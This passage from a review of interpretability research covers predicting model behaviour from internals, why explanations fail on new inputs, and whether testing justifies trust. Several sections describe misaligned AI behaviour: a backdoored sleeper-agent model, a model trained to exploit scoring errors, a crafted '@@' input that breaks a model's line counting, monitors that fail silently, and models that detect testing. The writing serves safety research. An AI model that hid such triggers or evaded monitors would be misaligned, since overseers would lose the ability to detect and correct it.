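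Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the prompts. The changes did not affect what the right answer was, but they made the model less accurate. Here the AUC measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. This table compares the best version of counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer:

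| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | AUC from confidence | AUC from counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Checking whether a price is in a range | Different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
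| Following an instruction about Harry Potter | Rephrased template | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. An ordinary probe, trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, had an AUC of 0.955 on familiar price questions, but this fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. The probe had relied on something that correlated with correct answers in the familiar prompts, whereas counterfactual simulation tested a step the model used to produce them.

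This need not conflict with the bracket study, in which heads that worked against a rule still helped to predict it, because the two studies addressed different questions. A head can be a sign of what a model has learned without helping to produce its answers. Checking the steps that led to a particular answer is more helpful for judging whether that answer is right.

The table also shows that the method works much better when researchers know the mechanism beforehand. It was nearly perfect on the task of naming the recipient, where they knew the steps. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they share is the multiple-choice format. On unfamiliar exam questions, the method did only slightly better than the model's own confidence, and on familiar ones it did slightly worse. It also needs the unfamiliar prompt, so it can flag a doubtful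 answer but can't list in advance the kinds of prompt that will cause trouble.

### A failure designed from a known mechanism

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, predicted a particular kind of problem. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as an old email. People can see when they are running out of room, but the model receives only a list of numbers that stand for words and parts of words, so it has to work out the length of the line.

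The researchers found that the model adds up the lengths of the words since the last line break and estimates the line width from earlier lines. Several attention heads compare these two numbers to estimate how much room is left, and the model then checks whether the next word will fit. In one test passage, lines could be up to 50 characters long and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", would have brought the line to 51 with the space before it, and the model gave a line break a probability of 79%. When the researchers replaced the internal record of the count with the record for another length, the model's decision changed accordingly.

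They then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. These heads normally look back from one line break to the previous one, which marks where the line began. But in listings of changes to computer code, they sometimes look back to the symbols "@@", which separate parts of the listing. The researchers reasoned that "@@" might therefore disrupt the heads in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. They inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The insertion split the heads' attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

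The researchers tried 180 other pairs of characters to check whether just any odd symbols would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the model's first choice. A few had a large effect, and most of these also came from computer code. Pairs that interfered more with the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The "@@" trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

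Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an attacker against it, without knowing why the attack worked. In this case, researchers started with the mechanism and worked out what would break it. Someone who had only seen the model format prose would have had little reason to try a symbol from code listings.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the line-breaking mechanism may have been so clear because the task is simple and the model performs it very well. Even so, their first attempts to understand it failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. They also left several questions open, such as how the model estimates the width from earlier lines of different lengths. They found one type of input that causes mistakes, but their experiment cannot show how many other types exist.

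### Telling robust solutions from brittle ones

Nobody has a mechanism as clear as this for most of what large models do. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a 2026 competition, tests whether internals can help predict behaviour without one (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Each entry receives a difficult mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed in a specified way.

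In one problem, for example, the model must find a length in a triangle with given sides. The organisers wrote a short program that calculates the right answer for other side lengths, so they can produce as many versions as they like. They count a solution as brittle if the model gets most of the new versions wrong. They planned to use 180 problems and at least eight leading models, and to keep 30 of the problems secret for the final test. Half of the 180 had never appeared on the internet, so the models are less likely to have memorised them.

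The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. A probe that read the model's internal activity at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier's results varied by about 10 percentage points and the probe's by about 8, so the probe may have been hardly better than guessing. The classifier did better, and using it didn't require knowing how the model solved the problem.

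Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month. A good winning score would not necessarily show that understanding a model's internals helps, because the rules also let teams use output probabilities and other evidence from outside the model. Comparing the best entries that used internals with the best that did not would be more informative.

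### Searches for planted faults

Another way to test tools that examine a model's internals is to hide a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth had access to neither the internals nor the training data, and failed. Since the successful teams had access to both, the result does not show how much the internals contributed.

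In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. The team built probes from simple text, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". The probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, although the team had built them without using the trigger. The team warned that the misbehaviour might have been easy to detect because of how researchers had trained it into the models.

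More recent comparisons are less favourable. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator used various tools to look for hidden behaviours in models. Tools that read the models' internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made almost no difference on a group trained differently. The best tools for questioning the models from outside did better than any that read their internals.

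Investigators may also succeed with internal tools only because the answer could have been obtained by questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by testing models whose explanations of their decisions are truthful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Access to the internals helped only when a method could pick out the features that affected the decision.

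### Predicting faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for examining a model's internals on odd behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 had to explain code that defined a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplied a random fraction by the first number, rounded down and added the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it could return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, because the names "max" and "min" suggested that the first number was an upper limit. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

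An AI investigator found thousands of such cases by running models on real user conversations, looking for unexpected answers and editing the prompts to see what caused them. The researchers turned the results into true-or-false predictions, such as "renaming these inputs would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a prediction as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and left out the unclear cases.

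They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge 1,294 of these predictions about Gemma. It always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three internal tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen word.
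- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are most active at a chosen word.

None of the tools helped. Across the settings the researchers tried on Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every result was consistent with no change. Two other AI models used as predictors did no better with the tools. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use them and found none.

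The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but at other times they missed the cause or were misleading. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the model's behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made this causal link explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

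This helps explain why planted faults are easier to find. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word can show up in the model's internal activity even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In the `randomNum` case, everything that caused the mistake was already in the prompt, and it was hard to work out which part mattered.

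Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the prompt or the model's activity, since that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against methods that make these changes, such as counterfactual simulation. All three tools also read a model's activity without tracing how its parts work together, so an approach that does trace this, like Gurnee and colleagues', might do better.

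The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved a great deal and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behaviour just as well. The models had apparently learned from those examples, and showed no sign of special access to their own internals.

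### What carries over to large deployed models

People have predicted unfamiliar behaviour from a model's internals, but each success depended on knowledge that developers of large models often lack. Li and colleagues knew the two rules their models might learn. Huang and colleagues knew at least part of the right method for each task, and Gurnee and colleagues had traced most of the mechanism before they designed the failure. Lee and colleagues judged four common families of interpretability methods and found that none fully met their standards for falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims.

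The bracket method would be hard to apply to the largest language models because it compares many copies with different behaviour, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of such a model. It is more practical for smaller systems, such as the networks that read chest X-rays. A hospital could train many of these, test some on X-rays of infants and look for an internal sign that identifies those that allow for a child's larger heart. But once the hospital has enough X-rays of infants to confirm the sign, it can usually test every network on them directly. The sign would save work mainly if it also worked for new networks or other rare patients.

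Counterfactual simulation is closer to practical use, at least for tasks with a clear structure. Huang and colleagues suggest using it for medical records in which a model has to refer to entries in a database. A hospital could have staff check the answers that score badly. But scoring each answer requires running the model many more times, and the method has not yet been shown to work on open-ended tasks such as those that led to Anthropic's security incidents.

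Predicted failures like the "@@" trick are useful because researchers can check a guess about the mechanism by running one more test, and they lose little time if it is wrong. It is less clear how often internals will suggest tests that nobody would otherwise think of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an internal tool had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

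Reliable predictions would be most valuable in situations too dangerous to test, which is also where this research is hardest to apply. Nobody can confirm such a prediction in advance, so people have to judge a tool by its results in cases they can check. So far, tools that read a model's internal activity have done well mainly on faults that researchers planted. If one of these tools indicated that a model would refuse a real chance to seize power, the result should add little to the confidence developers already had from testing the model's behaviour.

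## Why can an explanation of a model fail in new situations?

Researchers usually work out how a model does something by studying it on a limited set of inputs. Their explanation can fit those inputs but be wrong about others, just as the model's own rule can. For example, Li and colleagues found that a quarter of their sign-matching heads changed roles on unfamiliar strings of brackets. Explanations also depend on the tools researchers use to find them, which have their own weaknesses.

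### Simplified models that stop matching the original

A network is usually too complicated to interpret directly, so researchers simplify it first. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to complete strings containing twenty types of bracket. For example, the only closing bracket that fits after `([]` is `)`. No training string had brackets nested more than ten deep.

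The networks learned a method much like one people had already written for this task. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is. The second layer uses these depths to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so that the network can output the matching closing bracket. For this search, the second layer calculates a query and a key for each position, each a list of 32 numbers. Each position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query.

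The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and calculated the directions in which they varied most. They deleted all but the few strongest directions and ran the network again. With only four of the 32 directions left, the network gave the same answers as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that four directions explained the search.

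On strings with new patterns, the original network still got nearly every answer right, but the simplified version gave different answers from the original much more often. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled adequately.

The strongest directions seem to have recorded mainly coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These facts were nearly enough for the familiar strings, which were short. In harder strings, the simplified version tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The original could tell these brackets apart because it also used weaker directions. Some of these weaker directions may matter only at depths above ten, in which case the 1,000 training strings could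 not have revealed them.

A simplified version can also do better than the original. In another experiment, the researchers made each position attend only to its best match, a change that did not depend on any sample of data. The simplified network closely followed the original except on deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate because the original sometimes found the right bracket but also attended to others.

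If the simplified version does worse than the original model, people who rely on it may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If it does better, they may give the model a task that it will fail.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks that predicted the next character of Java programs. One attention head helped copy names from earlier in the program. When the researchers simplified this head, the network's predictions for repeated words matched those of the original network 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in programming languages it had not been trained on. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a network can often guess from the nearby text.

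The gap did not appear in a third task, in which networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplification worked just as well when instructions combined other words with a verb that had only appeared alone in training, probably because the network represented that verb much like the others. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

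Biologists have had the same trouble with the retina, which they tested for a long time with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have shown what the cells do.

### Tools that go out of date when the data change

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a model's activity on a particular body of text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the text changes. Suppose a model's activity on familiar text lies along one direction, which the autoencoder has learned. If the activity on new text lies along a direction 30 degrees away, describing it with the old direction misses sin²(30°), or a quarter, of its squared length.

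Real activity has many directions, so the general result compares two sets of them. Let Π_new stand for the r directions in which the model's activity is strongest on the new text, and Π_old for the r main directions of the autoencoder's features. The gap between them is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_old‖,

which is 0 if the two sets cover the same space. Compared with the best possible set of r directions, the old set loses at least

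(γ/2)Δ²

of the activity, where γ is the difference in strength between the weakest of the r new directions and the next one after it. Any gap therefore costs something as long as γ is above 0. When Lim and colleagues gradually changed the inputs to a small test network, the autoencoder's errors grew steadily.

They also developed a quick repair, which rotates the features towards the new directions and then adjusts them to fit the new activity. In one example, GPT-2 had to predict the word "American", and the researchers examined three active features of a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. In the original transcoder, these features favoured unrelated words over nationalities, with a score of −0.55. After the repair, they favoured nationalities, with a score of +1.39. If the repaired transcoder is right, the original explanation had the effect backwards.

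The repair takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models tested. On Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, it raised the main measure of faithfulness only from 0.572 to 0.597. It also needs about 2,000 samples of the model's activity in the new situation, so it can't correct an explanation before that situation arises. Barez and colleagues add that these tools fail silently. A monitor whose features no longer track the right concept stops raising alarms.

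Probes can fail in the same way. An ordinary probe in Huang and colleagues' study became much less accurate when prices appeared in a different currency format. Switching to sparse autoencoders has not solved the problem. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes that read all of the model's activity, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. That year, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no consistent advantage for autoencoders across more than a hundred data sets, including some with shifted data. An ordinary probe may work well on new data, as Google DeepMind's did, but researchers cannot tell whether it will from its accuracy on familiar data.

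### Features that depend on the training run

If a sparse autoencoder found the features that a model uses, training it again should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, with different random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to the closest feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if they pointed in nearly the same direction.

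For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. In each of the nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in another run responded to a few letters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A team that trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the first feature. Some older types of autoencoder gave more consistent results across runs, but larger autoencoders tended to be less consistent than smaller ones.

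The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the model Gemma 2, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is the usual sign that an autoencoder has worked, but it is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

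A less worrying interpretation is that different runs may divide the same space into features differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which the unstable features carried little information useful for reconstruction or prediction, and in which groups of them covered the same space from one run to another. This would make the differences mostly harmless for someone who wants a general picture of the model. It is less reassuring for someone looking for one particular feature, because whether that feature appears separately may depend on the run.

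Explanations can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training in every run, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. It would therefore be reasonable to expect an updated model to contain such a head, but the head might be in a different place, and a monitor set to the old location could miss it.

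### Several explanations that fit the same network

More than one explanation of the same network on the same data can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network learned XOR, a rule that gives "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. An algorithm could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It could also check separately for only the first input being on and only the second being on, then answer "yes" if either check succeeds.

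The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether the output changed as it should under each algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding a circuit that could compute XOR on its own and then interpreting its neurons. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and the same circuit had several valid interpretations.

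XOR has only four possible inputs, so all of the network's answers can be checked despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity matters more if an engineer wants to change the network, since two explanations can assign different roles to the same neuron. In a larger network, two explanations may also give the same predictions for every input that researchers have tried but different predictions for the next one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a single correct explanation and require only that an explanation help them predict or control the network's behaviour. Explanations that always give the same predictions could then coexist, like Quine's two translation manuals.

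The standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can pass the test for any algorithm. This is because a sufficiently complicated translation can do the algorithm's computation itself. For example, it could compare two symbols, so that a network that never compares them appears to do so.

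Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which can rotate or stretch the activity but not perform such calculations. Sutter and colleagues reply that nothing in the test justifies this limit. The limit depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If that assumption is wrong, a linear translation may miss a step the network carries out.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two judgements agree. If the child really uses a general idea of sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If it fails, the original explanation described something that worked only for shapes and faces. Similarly, a step that researchers find inside a network may exist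 only for the inputs they used to find it.

Prediction on unfamiliar inputs is therefore the best way to choose between rival explanations. Huang and colleagues' method, which used only linear translations, passed such a test on several tasks. But a successful prediction supports an explanation only for cases similar to those tested. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation η-faithful if its output matches the circuit's with an error of at most η over the inputs of a stated task, so the definition does not cover other inputs.

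### Why finding no deceptive mechanism is weak evidence

If a company searches a large model for a mechanism that produces deception and finds none, the model may still contain one. Ruling it out would require a complete inventory of the model's mechanisms, which nobody has for a large model. A partial search still provides some evidence, and its strength depends on how much of the model the search covers.

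Barez and colleagues imagine a search that covers 30% of a model's computation. Let q be the chance, before the search, that the model contains a deceptive mechanism, and let c be the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is

q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)].

Suppose q is 20% and the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation. Then c is 30%, and the search lowers the chance only from 20% to about 15%. If the mechanism instead has three parts in unrelated places, and researchers would recognise it only if they saw all three, c is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the chance stays at almost 20%. For a mechanism in one place, a search that covered 90% of the computation would lower the chance to about 2%.

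These figures are based on the generous assumption that researchers would recognise whatever they looked at. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them contributes to deception, so the team concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless descriptions, which the team never examined, could still contribute to deception.

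A sparse autoencoder can also merge two features into one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it cannot reliably separate features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. If deception in the sample always came from characters in spy novels, the autoencoder might learn a single feature for deception and spy fiction, and researchers might label it "spy fiction". If that feature then became active while the model was writing a report to its user, they would have no reason to suspect deception.

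Researchers sometimes search a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The stand-in may reproduce the model's activity by a different method, so it may contain a mechanism that the original lacks, or lack one that the original has. Barez and colleagues conclude that such a search can show only that the stand-in contained no deceptive mechanism that the researchers could find.

Researchers can test a stand-in for a model by making matching changes inside both and comparing the effects. A stand-in that passes many such tests deserves more confidence, but the tests still cover only particular inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much two networks' internal methods can differ when their results are nearly the same. No useful limit of this kind exists yet for large models.

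Partial understanding can therefore make people more confident than they should be. A company that has correctly explained a few of its model's mechanisms may assume that the rest work in similar ways, or may remove one harmful circuit without noticing that a backup has taken over. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the model the search covered. For example, reports would replace "no deception circuit exists" with "no deception circuit was found among the most influential tenth of the connections examined." This wording is less reassuring, but it lets readers judge how strong the evidence is.

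### How ambitious should interpretability be?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like a brain scan for AI, which could find lying, power-seeking and other faults before a company releases a model. He expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, but warned that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged many more researchers to work on interpretability and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

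Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach is on course to give very reliable assurance about extremely capable systems. The available tools make errors and leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and it is hard to prove that something is absent. But interpretability can catch some problems that other checks miss, so Nanda considers it worth having as one layer of protection.

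Amodei and Nanda agree that looking inside models is useful, but disagree about whether a scan that finds no problems could ever be strong evidence that a model is safe. That would require tools that cover nearly all of a model and keep working in situations unlike those in which researchers developed them. The evidence up to late 2026 fits Nanda's view better. Barez and colleagues report that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, work less well when the data change and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also expect the gap to widen if models keep improving faster than the tools. This supports Amodei's claim that the matter is urgent, but makes his 2027 goal look very difficult.

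In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models, it would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on related tasks and use the simplest method that worked. With this approach, researchers can quickly drop a tool for studying a model's internals if it works no better than asking the model simple questions. But a method that does well on today's test tasks may not do well on the problem those tasks are meant to represent, especially if future models are very different.

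Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that same month that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. Some models are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, such as an honest model and one that only pretends to be honest. Gao compares understanding a network to debugging a program, where seeing what the program does at each step can save a lot of guessing. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress by checking whether their circuits are getting simpler and more faithful. Cammarata's work on readable neurons has since given this effort some encouragement, though it concerns the parts of a network more than how they work together.

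Barez and colleagues argue that complete understanding may be unattainable, and that waiting for it would deprive people of the benefits of useful systems and limit what researchers learn from their use. They would let developers release most AI services that meet clearly defined practical standards, with exceptions for areas where mistakes are especially harmful. People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A practical standard may be enough for a translation tool, while the case for seeking more complete understanding is strongest for systems whose mistakes nobody could correct.

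Biderman and colleagues argue for putting more effort into studying training. They consider it more useful to ask why training produced a behaviour than why a finished model showed it, because an account of training could apply to every model the process produces. They describe three stages of progress: predicting a model's properties before training ends, adjusting training when something goes wrong, and designing training to reliably produce the desired properties.

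Developers could also build models that are easier to read. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they found circuits about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Researchers can read such a model directly instead of relying on a stand-in. However, these models need much more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Barez and colleagues note that the systems people use still have conventional designs. If researchers study a readable model to learn about a conventional one, the readable model becomes a stand-in too, and they have to show that the two work the same way.

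## Can test results and safeguards justify trust without understanding?

A full explanation of a large model may be years away, but people want to use such models now. People already rely on many things they do not understand. Perhaps good tests, together with limits on the harm a system can do, are enough to justify trusting it when its algorithm is unknown.

### Reliability without transparency

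Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. A child can know that there is a tree outside the window without knowing how eyes work, because good eyesight in daylight is reliable. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They argue that the grounds for trusting a large simulation's results have to come from outside it, because nobody can survey its every step. Programmers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can vary the assumptions to see whether the results still hold. They can check whether earlier uses succeeded and consult experts on the subject.

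In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning. Evidence of reliability can come from an algorithm's technical performance, from the scientific practice around it, and from how a research community comes to accept or reject it. A microscope has all three kinds of evidence. Its makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

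Durán argues that a high test score alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still holds that nobody has good reason to believe the network's verdict about a person, since facial traits alone can't justify calling someone a criminal. The difference may have been in the photographs themselves, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out in 2017 that the published examples of non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly, while the criminals were frowning.

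Durán uses this case to argue that transparency does not help much, because a network's inner workings show how it reached a verdict, but not whether we should believe it. That seems too strong, because if researchers had found that the network was measuring smiles, they would have had an excellent reason to distrust it.

Shen argues that free testing, which means running a model at will on any data and any task, is sufficient for judging whether to trust the model, because the tester can measure how well it keeps any contract. Interpretability is therefore not necessary. Shen argues that it is not sufficient either, at least for complicated systems. Engineers can trust a very simple program after reading its code, but they test longer programs however carefully they have read them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in code that he had proved correct but had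 not tried. Shen concludes that free testing is also necessary for many real problems.

People already trust many devices without understanding how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop as the device proves reliable. Doctors read electrocardiograms without knowing how the machine works. Shen quotes the remark that a doctor who refused all black boxes would be left with a "stethoscope and little else".

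### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares algorithms that people can't explain to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers are still unsure why it works. London argues that medicine often has to rely on treatments it can't explain, and that it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate algorithm merely because people can explain it.

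Explanations in medicine have also been dangerously wrong. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs that suppressed them. The reasoning was plausible, and most heart specialists believed it until a large American trial compared deaths among patients who took a drug or a placebo. The two drugs in question did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

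Aspirin supports London's argument less well than it first appears. By 1980 it had an enormous record of safe use. Researchers then found that children who took it for flu or chickenpox had a higher risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, and doctors stopped recommending it for them. The good record with adults had hidden a danger to children, much as a tool's good record on adult X-rays can hide its failures on infants. But more observation corrected the mistake, because researchers discovered the danger by comparing sick children with healthy ones, without knowing the mechanism.

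Test results also carry over to later use more reliably for drugs than for AI systems. Aspirin is the same molecule every year, and human bodies are similar enough that a trial on a few thousand people is informative about millions. AI developers update models every few months, and a new version may have learned a different rule.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes nearly the opposite view in her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She has little faith in explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary, and one that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%.

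Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read from the start. American courts have used a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than a hundred facts about the person. Rudin and colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
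- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

Anyone can check whether a clerk has entered the right age and number of offences, and anyone can object to the rules themselves.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, though many people assume they are. She reasons that many rules usually fit the data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple enough to read. The same fact makes test scores inconclusive. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well.

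London could accept that proposal with little loss to his argument, which concerns cases where the opaque model is more accurate. Rudin's claim is most convincing for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure. The pneumonia models used this kind of data, and doctors could spot the asthma rule in the readable ones. But nobody has a readable model that can drive a taxi or hold a conversation as well as a large neural network, so rejecting opaque models for those tasks would mean going without such systems.

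### Reliable over what range?

A reliable process is reliable only over some range of situations. Good eyesight, for example, is reliable in daylight but not in fog. Durán includes this limit in his definition by borrowing a phrase from the philosopher William Alston, who says a reliable instrument would usually do well "over an appropriate range of cases". Whether a process counts as reliable therefore depends heavily on which range is appropriate.

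When a hospital runs an adult X-ray tool on a newborn, it is using a tool that does well on chest X-rays in general but that nobody has tested on newborns. Both descriptions are true, and reliabilism by itself does not determine which one should decide whether to believe the result. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem. An error-rate bound calculated from a flawless test record has the same limit, since it applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests.

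Shen's proof has a matching gap, because it assumes that testers can run the model on any data, when they can only use data they have. Nobody can test an X-ray tool on lung images of a disease that has not appeared yet, and testers can't present a convincing situation to a model that can detect it is being tested. Shen acknowledges that in such cases people have to infer a model's behaviour from its performance on substitute data. Being able to run the model is then not enough, because the conclusion also depends on how closely the substitute data resemble the real data.

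A good reliabilist reply is that explanations also hold only within limited ranges, and many have failed outside them, so the objection doesn't favour current interpretability methods. The reliabilist can add that reliability is more than a record of past results. Durán defines it as a propensity, meaning what the system would do if a case arose, and some evidence about propensities goes beyond the cases already tested.

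Shen gives examples of such evidence. Some networks are designed so that they provably give the same answer whatever order their inputs come in, and this holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. If engineers build a physics simulator into a program that controls a robot, the program's decisions will be consistent with the physics they included. These guarantees come from the design, so nobody has to examine the trained weights.

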